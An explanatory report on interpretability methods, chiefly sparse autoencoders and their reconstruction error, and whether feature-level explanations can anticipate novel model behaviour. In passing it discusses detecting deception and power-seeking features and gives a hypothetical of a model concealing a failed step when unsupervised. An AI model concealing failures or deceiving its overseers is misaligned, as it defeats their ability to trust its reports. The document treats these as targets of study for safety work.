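# Can feature-level explanations of AI models anticipate novel behaviour when part of the model stays unexplained?

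## Features, dictionaries and what counts as anticipating a behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. Training sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its computation, but no one specifies what each weight is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out after training by breaking the computation into pieces a person can understand. One of its main tools since 2023 has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into a sum of learned pieces. People can often label these pieces, with names such as "Arabic script", "the Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in code".

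The features extracted from a model's activity never add up exactly to that activity. Anyone predicting how the model will behave in an unforeseen situation has to reason from the named features and allow for the remainder. Whether that can work is mostly an empirical question, but it also depends on how one defines a feature, an explanation and a prediction.

### Activations, features and superposition

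At each layer, the model computes a vector for each token, called the activation, which typically has a few thousand entries. A person can learn little from reading the entries one by one. In word embeddings, an older and simpler kind of representation, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Results like this led researchers to look for meaning in directions in the vector space.

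The linear representation hypothesis turns that observation into a general claim: an activation is approximately a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each property that the model keeps track of. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it as

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

where $\rho_j(x)$ measures how far property $j$ holds of the input $x$ (being in French, say, or mentioning a dog) and $w_j$ is the direction for that property. The model may compute $\rho_j$ in a complicated, nonlinear way. Only the last step, from properties to vector, has to be linear.

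The meaning of "property" is less settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining features as properties of the input that humans can understand, but noted that this would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding model might discover before humans have a concept for it. They tentatively preferred to define a feature as any property for which a sufficiently large network would reliably reserve a neuron, though they conceded that this is slightly circular. A feature also doesn't have to be one-dimensional. Chris Olah argued in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the important part of the linear representation hypothesis is that features add together and that scaling one changes its intensity. On that reading, the days of the week could share a small subspace, with midnight on Tuesday lying between Tuesday and Wednesday.

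A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can exploit this to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. They trained a toy network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present nearly all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

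A smaller case from Shi and colleagues shows the price. Let two independent properties, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each be present (value 1) with probability $p$ and otherwise absent (value 0), and let the network store both in the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ means that the first property is present, a negative $h$ the second. A readout that keeps only the positive part of $h$, or of $-h$, goes wrong only when both are present, because then $h = 0$, exactly as if neither were. The share of each property's variance that it recovers is

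$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is about 0.99 at $p = 0.01$. The best purely linear readout recovers one half, however rare the properties are. A poor score for a linear readout is therefore no proof that the model lacks a feature. The example also bears on novelty. The code fails only on a combination that almost never occurred, and an unfamiliar input is a likely place for combinations of that kind.

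Researchers now dispute how much real language models depend on superposition. The main evidence for it was that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons of a model's MLP layers (the blocks between its attention layers) are as sparse a basis as SAEs. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further, arguing that the field had misread its early evidence. Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, suggest that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) have one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *I Can See Everything*, considers this a solid contribution but overstated in some ways. If the result holds up, an explanation in terms of neurons would have no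 reconstruction error, since neurons are the model's own parts, but some neurons would still lack a clear description, and that unexplained part could not yet be ignored.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes one activation $\mathbf{x}$ with $d$ entries and rebuilds it from a dictionary of $m$ vectors, where $m$ is much larger than $d$. Each of these vectors is a latent. Many papers call latents "features", but a latent is something the SAE has learned, and it may not match a feature that the model uses.

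Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give the arithmetic in a form that covers most designs. The encoder subtracts a learned offset from the activation, multiplies by a matrix and adds a second offset, which yields one number per latent. A sparsity rule $\sigma$ then sets most of those numbers to zero:

$$\mathrm{hidden}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma\big(\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

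Two common rules are TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest numbers and zeroes the rest, and JumpReLU, which keeps each number that exceeds a threshold learned for its latent. Given the values 5.1, 0.3, 2.2 and 1.9, TopK with $k = 2$ keeps 5.1 and 2.2, while JumpReLU with every threshold at 1.5 also keeps 1.9. JumpReLU can therefore use more latents on some tokens than on others.

The decoder multiplies each surviving number by its latent's direction and adds the results:

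$$\mathrm{Sae}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathrm{hidden}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Training adjusts both matrices and the offsets to make the following loss small over a large sample of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \mathrm{Sae}(\mathbf{x})\|_2^2 + S(\mathrm{hidden}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second, $S$, penalizes the use of many latents. TopK needs no such penalty, so its $S$ is 0. For JumpReLU, $S$ is a constant $\lambda$ times the number of active latents. Older SAEs set only negative numbers to zero and added an L1 penalty on the total size of the latents' activations.

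Three quantities describe the result. The reconstruction error is whatever the rebuilding missed, L0 is the average number of active latents, and the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the size of the error with the overall spread of the activations:

$$\mathrm{SaeError}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} - \mathrm{Sae}(\mathbf{x})$$

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\,\|\mathrm{hidden}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$$

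$$\mathrm{FVU} = 1 - R^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \mathrm{Sae}(\mathbf{x})\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}]\|_2^2}$$

The symbol $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts nonzero entries. An FVU of 0 means the SAE reconstructs the activations perfectly, and an SAE that always returned the average activation would have an FVU of 1. A higher L0 means more active latents, which usually lower the FVU but make the explanation longer.

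In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The largest had about 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance, so the FVU was at most 0.35. About 65% of the 34 million latents were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million that were.

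Because $\mathbf{x} = \mathrm{Sae}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathrm{SaeError}(\mathbf{x})$ holds exactly, no part of the activation is lost until someone drops the error term. A linear map can predict part of that term from the activation itself. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is an average, so it can be low even when the error on one unusual token is large, and unusual tokens are the ones that matter for unforeseen behaviour.

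Engels and colleagues use "dark matter" to mean the variance that an SAE leaves unexplained, while Olah uses it to mean features so rare that a dictionary cannot find them.

### How latents get their labels

Training produces a direction for each latent but no description of it. People cannot describe millions of latents by hand, so another language model does it. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open pipeline for this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran ten million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they then gave Llama 3.1 70B Instruct 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and asked for a short description. One latent was active on phrases about returning to something, circling back and being forced to retreat, and its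 label was words for movement or change, often implying a return or reversal. The researchers put the cost at $200 per million latents.

At this point a label is only a guess about a pattern, so the next step is to use it to make predictions. A scoring model receives the label and new passages and picks out those on which it expects the latent to be active, a test Paulo and colleagues call detection. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in the passages are marked and the scorer judges whether the marks are in the right place. A label that captures the right word but the wrong context can do well at fuzzing and badly at detection, so the two scores together are more informative than either alone. *DLM-Scope* (2026), a study of SAEs on language models that generate text by diffusion, still uses the same two stages, with evidence drawn from held-out text.

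These scores are easy to overrate. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard benchmark for SAEs, uses fourteen passages to test each latent: ten random ones, two on which the latent is most active, and two sampled in proportion to activation. A typical latent is inactive on nearly all random text, so a judge that marked no passages would be correct on about ten of the fourteen.

The choice of passages also affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from only the strongest examples are specific but miss much of what the latent responds to, while those written from the whole range of strengths can become too vague to mean anything. Labelling is hardest for latents that are rarely active. In an SAE with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 30% were active at most 200 times in the ten million tokens and 15% were never active, so many of these latents provide little or no evidence for a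 label.

Anthropic's researchers also distinguished a latent's specificity, the chance that the concept is present when the latent is active, from its sensitivity, the chance that the latent is active when the concept is present. Sensitivity is harder to measure because someone first has to find the concept in a large body of text. The researchers had Claude rate 160,000 snippets for each of several concepts and found that the latents did not match their loose labels perfectly. Some evidence suggested that several latents together cover a broad topic. The distinction matters for forecasting because a forecaster who sees the "deception" latent stay inactive and concludes that no deception is under way is relying on sensitivity, which the usual label scores test much less thoroughly than specificity.

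What activates a latent can also differ from what the latent does to the model's output. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although the inputs that activate it follow no simple pattern. Its detection score was 0.6. For such cases they proposed intervention scoring, which increases the latent's activation, has the model generate text, and measures how much more probable a scorer finds the label given that text than given ordinary output. A label scored this way is closer to a claim about behaviour, but most published labels describe inputs.

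High scores do not show that the latents are the model's own features, either. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers kept the directions of some SAEs close to their random starting values during training. These SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

### The hope of a complete list

Elhage and colleagues gave a reason in 2022 for labelling every latent in a model, even though most concern things like train tunnels and the grammar of retreat. They wanted grounds for confidence that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. Testing cannot supply those grounds, because testers only try what occurs to them. A method for identifying and going through all of a model's features would let researchers make statements about everything the network can do. They hoped in particular that it would catch "unknown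 unknowns", safety problems that nobody had thought to look for.

Olah (2023) expressed the same hope in *Interpretability Dreams*. Machine learning usually measures average performance over a distribution of inputs, whereas "this model will never lie" is a claim about the worst case, including inputs unlike any in training. There are far too many possible inputs to check, but a complete set of features would be finite, and going through it might amount to surveying all of the model's behaviour "in some sense". Olah called this idea, since named enumerative safety, vague and highly speculative.

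For it to work, every behaviour would have to pass through features, the list would have to contain all of those features, and each description would have to be right. People would also have to be able to tell, from the entries and their connections, which behaviours the model could produce. A dictionary with an FVU of 0.35 is incomplete, and the last condition is also hard to meet. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned against reading much into that, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. Any model trained on human writing will probably represent deceit in some way. Ruling out a behaviour therefore means ruling out a circuit, a set of features wired together to carry it out, and a list of features is only a first step towards that.

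Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, objects to the premise behind the plan to list all of a network's features. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind and wrote in a personal capacity, separates two forms of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak form holds that some or many of a network's features are directions, and the strong form holds that all or nearly all of them are. The evidence for the weak form is good, but the plan needs the strong form, and finding more directions does little to confirm it. The plan also needs each direction to have a meaning that a person can grasp in isolation. Smith's counterexample is the counter in a program's loop, which has a definite job but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. Someone reading the passages that activate such a feature would have trouble recognising it as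 a counter.

A larger dictionary may not solve this problem. Smith imagines a model that represents three colours and three shapes with six features, and an SAE with spare latents that learns one for each of the nine coloured shapes. The SAE's longer dictionary makes it harder to see that the model represents colour and shape separately.

Smith's deeper point, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can behave as if it knows something without any part of it representing that knowledge. Suppose AlphaZero, the chess program, prefers one move to another after searching 200 moves deep. The reasons for that preference may exist only in the search as a whole. Similarly, a bacterium pursues reproduction effectively with no internal symbol for it. If a language model came to pursue a goal this way, the goal might not appear in a list of its features, no matter how long the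 list was.

It is hard to say how much weight this objection deserves. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights, so the chess case establishes only a possibility. Elhage and colleagues expect linear features to be common because the next layer can read such a feature in a single step. One commenter on Smith's essay pointed out that current methods cannot distinguish between the strong hypothesis being false and its being true with features that humans fail to understand, and Smith agreed that testing the hypothesis by itself is difficult. Smith also says that part of the programme survives the objection, because looking for examples of worrying representations does not require a complete list of features. For forecasting, this means that an alarming feature on the list can be a warning, but the absence of one is weak grounds for reassurance.

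### New inputs, new abilities and overlooked behaviour

A forecast can be a probability rather than a guarantee, and it can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. But "novel behaviour" covers situations that require quite different things from an explanation. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) treat predicting what a model does in new situations as a separate problem from predicting which capabilities will arise in training. A third case should be considered alongside these two.

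Sometimes only the input is new. For example, a company might test a model in short English conversations and then have it manage a mailbox for a month. The weights and whatever features they compute stay the same, but the explanation may fail because the dictionary and its labels both come from a sample of ordinary text.

A new ability in a later or larger model is harder to anticipate. The features behind it may not exist yet in any model that researchers can examine, so even a flawless explanation of today's model would not describe them. To forecast the ability, researchers would need to know something about how training builds new features out of old ones, or at least find an early trace of the ability before it shows in the output.

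Another kind of novel behaviour is one that the model already produces, or readily would, on ordinary inputs, but that nobody has looked for. For example, a model might defer to users who mention their job title, but no test varies job titles. A dictionary should work best for this kind of behaviour, because the relevant features are active on familiar text. Someone inspecting the latents could notice the pattern and predict the behaviour before anyone sees it.

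Hindsight is the chief danger in all three situations. In his essay, Olah warns that it is easy to find plausible evidence for a wrong hypothesis about a network. For example, a linear readout can seem to find a dog-head detector in a layer that has only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. Once a behaviour is known, a search through millions of labelled latents will nearly always find a few that seem to explain it. A forecast therefore counts as anticipation only if somebody made it before the behaviour was seen.

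To count as anticipation, a forecast based on features must also beat one made without access to the model's internals. An outside forecaster can know how earlier models behaved, what went into training, how scores have risen with model size, and what the model does on similar prompts. Sharkey and colleagues likewise call for comparing interpretability methods with baselines that do not use interpretability. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from the finding that an activation carries some information about a feature up to an account that predicts "internal and behavioral counterfactuals it was not fitted to". The top level comes close to what anticipation requires, but it does not include a comparison with an outside forecaster.

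Suppose a team studies a model's latents and gives an 80% chance that the model will conceal a failed step when working unsupervised, while an outsider who has only used the model says 60%. If the concealment happens, the squared errors are 0.04 and 0.16, so studying the latents improved the forecast. If the outsider had also said 80%, studying the latents would have added nothing to the forecast, however convincing the team's account of them. A single success could be luck, so a fair comparison needs a series of forecasts that includes false alarms.

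## What the reconstruction error contains

How much a forecaster should worry about the unexplained part of an activation depends on what that part contains. If the reconstruction error were random noise, it would only add a little uncertainty to every forecast. If it held ordinary features that the SAE's dictionary was too small to include, a large enough dictionary would capture them. But it could also hold structure that no sum of a few fixed directions can express, and a larger dictionary would never remove that part of the error. Engels and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by testing how predictable the error is.

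### Predicting the error from the activation

The researchers used three open models, two sizes of Gemma 2 (2 billion and 9 billion weights) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), with 329 SAEs that other groups had trained and published in the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections. The text was 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large public corpus. The researchers dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily, which left about 247,000 activations. They fitted their regressions on 150,000 of these and scored them on the other 97,000.

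One regression predicts only how large the error is. It fits a single vector $\mathbf{a}$ so that $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is as close as possible to the squared length of the error on each token. Across models, layers and dictionary sizes, the best vector accounted for 70 to 95% of the variance, although the scores were lower in the first few layers and fell steeply in the last few. Engels and colleagues also tried simpler predictors: the identity of the token, the number of active latents, the length of the activation and the model's own loss. These generally did much worse, and only token identity ever beat the regression on the activation, in the earliest layers.

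An error that consists of missing features would behave in this way, for a simple reason. Suppose all features lie at right angles to one another, and each missing feature $i$ has a direction $\mathbf{y}_i$ of length 1 and is either absent or present at a fixed strength $s_i$. Then the vector that adds up the missing directions, each weighted by its strength, predicts the size of the error perfectly:

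$$\mathbf{a} = \sum_i s_i\,\mathbf{y}_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i\ \text{present}} s_i^2 = \|\mathrm{SaeError}(\mathbf{x})\|_2^2$$

If two missing features with strengths 3 and 2 are both present, each side equals 9 + 4 = 13. The features the SAE learned contribute nothing because they are at right angles to $\mathbf{a}$. Real features overlap slightly and vary in strength, so the prediction is only approximate for them.

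Predicting the whole error vector is harder, since the direction has to be right as well as the length. Here Engels and colleagues fitted a matrix $\mathbf{B}$ that turns the activation into a guess at the error, and used it to divide the error in two:

$$\mathrm{LinearError}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{B}\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathrm{NonlinearError}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{SaeError}(\mathbf{x}) - \mathbf{B}\mathbf{x}$$

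The nonlinear FVU is the share of the activations' variance that remains unexplained after adding the matrix's guess to the SAE's reconstruction:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(\mathbf{x},\ \mathrm{Sae}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{B}\mathbf{x}\big)$$

The matrix accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, and for less when the dictionary was larger or used more latents per token. The matrix does more than correct for shrinkage. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations they stand in for. If the matrix only restored the lost length, the predicted error would point the same way as the activation, with a cosine similarity close to 1, but the researchers measured about 0.5.

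Being able to predict the error does not explain it. For an activation with thousands of entries, $\mathbf{B}$ contains millions of unlabelled numbers. The regression shows that the SAEs miss whole regions of activation space that a linear map can capture, which gives some hope that a better dictionary could find and name what is there.

Larger dictionaries are less likely to remove the nonlinear part. At the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, it stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew at a fixed L0. It fell somewhat with dictionary size at other layers, but the published SAEs for those layers cover too few settings to be sure. Allowing more active latents per token did reduce the nonlinear part.

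### Gemma 2 9B at layer 20

The numbers are easiest to follow for one layer of one model. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues took SAEs with about 60 active latents per token and sizes from roughly 16,000 to a million latents. They fitted a curve for the total error as a function of the number of latents $W$, and a flat line for the nonlinear part:

$$\mathrm{FVU}(W) \approx 0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}, \qquad \mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{nonlinear}} \approx 0.122$$

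At 16,000 latents, the term that depends on $W$ is 2.708 × 0.0465, or about 0.126, which gives a total of 0.312. At a million latents, the term is 2.708 × 0.0125, or about 0.034, which gives a total of 0.220. Making the dictionary more than sixty times as large therefore reduces the unexplained share of the variance from about 31% to 22%.

Engels and colleagues attribute the shrinking term to absent features, which a larger dictionary would add. They reason that the nonlinear error stays level as larger dictionaries find more features, so the features still to be found must be in the part that shrinks. The constant term, 0.186, is then the error that remains however large the dictionary gets. Of that, 0.122 is nonlinear error and the other 0.064 is linear.

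| Share of variance | 16,000 latents | 1 million latents | Limit of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent features | 12.6% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Persistent linear error | 6.4% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Nonlinear error | 12.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Total unexplained | 31.2% | 22.0% | 18.6% |

A larger dictionary changes the makeup of the error as well as its size. Nonlinear error makes up about 39% of what the smaller dictionary misses and about 55% of what the larger one misses. Halving the error from absent features takes a dictionary about nine times as large. Reaching 20% unexplained would take about 16 million latents, and reaching 19% would take about 850 million.

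Those last figures, and the line between absent features and persistent linear error, depend on extrapolating a trend. Researchers can measure the total and nonlinear error for any SAE they have, but they have to estimate where the curve would level off. The estimate of 0.186 comes from fitting a three-parameter curve to results from dictionaries of seven sizes. If someone trained a dictionary of a hundred million latents and the FVU fell to 0.16, much of the "persistent" linear error would turn out to have come from absent features. The nonlinear error of 0.122 is better supported within the tested range, but it is specific to this layer and sparsity.

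The error is also uneven across tokens, which the average does not show. For pairs of SAEs from this family, Engels and colleagues multiplied the smaller one's error on each token by a single constant and checked how well the result matched the larger one's error. The match was close for all the pairs, though weaker for SAEs far apart in size. When they split each token's error into linear and nonlinear parts, the linear part shrank as the dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear part changed little.

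A forecaster can't use a million-latent dictionary as an independent check on a token that the 16,000-latent one reconstructs badly, because the larger one will probably reconstruct it badly too. But a small SAE, which takes little compute, can show in advance where larger SAEs will leave more unexplained. Both conclusions come from Pile text, which is ordinary input, so they may not hold in situations unlike anything in it.

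### Missing features or the SAE's own mistakes

To interpret the two kinds of error, Engels and colleagues proposed a model of what an SAE gets wrong. They assume that only some of an activation is a sum of sparse linear features. The rest is a dense component, which might be noise or might be representations that don't fit into a few directions. The error then has three sources:

$$\mathrm{SaeError}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{Missing}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathrm{Dense}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathrm{Introduced}(\mathbf{x})$$

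The introduced error consists of mistakes about features the SAE has learned, such as a latent with a slightly wrong direction or the wrong strength. An SAE is a nonlinear function, so a linear map should have trouble predicting its mistakes. The natural guess is that the linear error consists of missing features and the dense component, while the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error.

No one knows the true ingredients of a real activation, so the researchers tested this guess on artificial ones. They used an SAE's output as the activation, so they knew every ingredient exactly. They hid part of the dictionary to imitate missing features, added noise to the activation to imitate a dense component, and added noise to the reconstruction to imitate mistakes introduced by the SAE. The dense component estimated from the linear error had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added to the activation,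 and the nonlinear error had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added to the reconstruction. The cross-correlations were 0.14 and 0.10. But the method failed when they built the artificial activations from random vectors, so it works only on data with the right structure. Real activations presumably resemble SAE output more than sums of random vectors, though it is unclear how much more.

Evidence from real activations supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. The size of the nonlinear error is harder to predict from the activation than the size of the linear error, which would be expected if the nonlinear error contained fewer missing features. This isn't conclusive, because features whose strengths vary a lot would also make the size harder to predict. Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each kind of error, starting from the 16,000-latent dictionary at layer 20 and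 using about 100 million tokens. The SAE trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on nonlinear error left 59%. Labels for the linear-error SAE's latents also predicted activity about five percentage points better.

Those gaps are small. An SAE explained 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error, so that error contains some structure an SAE can capture, and the resulting latents were only slightly harder to label than the others. Linear and nonlinear error do differ, but the division doesn't cleanly separate undiscovered features from junk. Both parts affect the model's next-token predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

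The encoder's choice of latents is unlikely to be the main cause of the nonlinear error. The encoder chooses latents in a single step, and a slower search could find a better combination. Engels and colleagues tried such a search, keeping the dictionaries and the number of latents fixed. They used gradient pursuit, an algorithm that builds up the combination greedily for each token. The total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. More plausible causes are the dictionary's directions or the restriction to a sum of only a few latents.

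Some of the error at one layer can be predicted from earlier parts of the model, but most of it can't. In Gemma 2, a layer's activation is the previous layer's activation plus what the attention and MLP blocks add. The outputs of the SAEs for these components predicted between 4 and 14% of the nonlinear error and between 6 and 10% of the total error. The reconstruction at layer 20 itself predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this result is less informative than it seems, because the nonlinear error is partly a function of that reconstruction.

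### Why a larger dictionary stops helping

The idea that the error has a floor came from OpenAI. In work first posted in 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on activations from a layer near the end of GPT-4 and measured how the error fell with training compute. With $C$ as the compute spent on the SAE, expressed as a fraction of what GPT-4's own pretraining took, their fit for the normalized error was

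$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

At a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, the formula gives an error of about 0.24. If the trend held, an SAE trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would still have an error of about 0.15, and no amount of compute would bring it below 0.09. This floor isn't comparable to the 0.186 for Gemma, because the models, the layers and the quantity on the horizontal axis differ, but both fits include a constant term. Gao and colleagues speculated that this term reflects parts of the activation with a denser structure than SAE features have, the simplest example being Gaussian noise.

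Some of the reconstruction error may come from curved features rather than noise. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, considered features that occupy several dimensions and whose values trace out a curve or surface, as the days of the week might lie around a circle. An SAE can describe such a shape only with straight directions. It can describe a circle of radius 1 with a few latents pointing along the axes, but a point halfway between two axes then needs two latents at a strength of about 0.71 each, a total of 1.41, while a single latent aimed directly at that point would need a strength of 1. Under an L1 penalty on total strength, the SAE therefore gains a little by adding more latents around the circle, each covering a smaller arc. Michaud and colleagues call this tiling, and in their experiments on a plain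 circle, adding latents kept helping until there were dozens of them.

Every latent spent on tiling is one that can't go to a feature the dictionary lacks. To see how serious this could become, Michaud and colleagues treated training as a budgeting problem. The SAE has $N$ latents and assigns $n_i$ of them to feature $i$, which occurs with frequency $p_i$ and costs $L_i(n_i)$ when it occurs:

$$\text{minimize}\ \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

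If each feature is simply on or off, one latent is enough for it, and the best policy is to cover the $N$ most common features. With curved features the cost falls only gradually. Suppose it falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$, and suppose feature frequencies fall with rank as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. When $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found still grows in proportion to the number of latents. When $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

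$$D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, a dictionary with ten times as many latents finds only about 5.4 times as many features. Even one curved feature can cause a large shortfall. In a simulation where the most common feature was curved and all the others were simple, a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

Worryingly, the usual measure, reconstruction error, wouldn't reveal this. It would keep falling as the dictionary grew, because finer tiling improves the reconstruction, even while rare features stayed undiscovered. In this model the loss also approaches zero, so this kind of curvature explains slow progress better than it explains a true floor. A floor would require some features whose loss levels off above zero no matter how many latents they get.

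Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs are in this regime, since no one has measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a real language model. In their experiments, when the artificial features varied in intensity as well as position, so that the points filled a ring instead of lying on a thin circle, the SAEs stopped tiling and extra latents soon stopped helping. If real features also vary in intensity, as Olah's account of them implies, curvature may use up few latents.

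Several design changes follow from these diagnoses. Engels and colleagues suggested adding a small dense channel alongside the SAE's sparse latents, or replacing the sparsity penalty. Goodfire has worked on a method called BSF, which recovers subspaces instead of single directions. *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, gives the example of a rabbit that takes up a few dimensions in a vision model, with the ears in one place and the face in another. Such a subspace should suit a curved feature much better than a row of separate latents. A good test would compare the error left by BSF and by an SAE when both give explanations of the same length.

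### Whether the remainder belongs to the network or to the method

All of these explanations are based on the assumption that researchers need a learned dictionary. But the activation is already an exact sum of contributions from the model's own parts, and each MLP neuron contributes its activation times a fixed vector. Researchers turned to dictionaries because neurons looked uninterpretable. If neurons are interpretable after all, the reconstruction error is only a by-product of using a dictionary.

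Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, makes this case mostly by re-examining old evidence. The best-known unreadable neuron, in an image model called InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who helped make it famous, now thinks it detects a V-shaped contour. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and rounded shapes reduce its activation. The last layer of InceptionV1 once seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

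Cammarata's experiment on network size bears most directly on superposition. If networks store unrelated things together when they run out of room, smaller networks should have more mixed neurons. Cammarata trained versions of a network across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the small ones had coarser neurons but not more mixed ones, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a large network has one for each kind. When a neuron does respond to several things, he usually finds that each response developed from the previous one during training. For example, a neuron in a language model that began by detecting "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

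The percentages for language models are weaker evidence. Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B found that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He says these figures depend on how one counts weak activations and what one accepts as a single thing. A 2023 project of his at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, but Mowshowitz points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a fairer comparison, in which Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons, still a large increase. But a sufficiently general description can fit almost any set of examples, and Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's standard for a single meaning is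 too loose.

Tests of whether a description can predict something avoid most of this difficulty. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is an easy comparison. In a harder test, they switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that any simulation could have repaired. The descriptions could also be used to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. In this case the explanation anticipated behaviour on an input nobody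 had seen, though only the behaviour of one neuron.

This work still leaves some of the model unexplained, but in different places. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons matter mainly when strongly active. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons do have several unrelated functions. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) notes that the activations they kept amount to 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks of each layer, for every token, which makes for a very long explanation.

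inneratom-ai then applied the same limit, a 2.9% rise in loss, to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In all four families of ordinary dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for instance, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5%. The number of neurons went up all the same, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Readable neurons don't guarantee a readable model if the account of each token keeps getting longer, and it is the largest models whose behaviour people most want to forecast.

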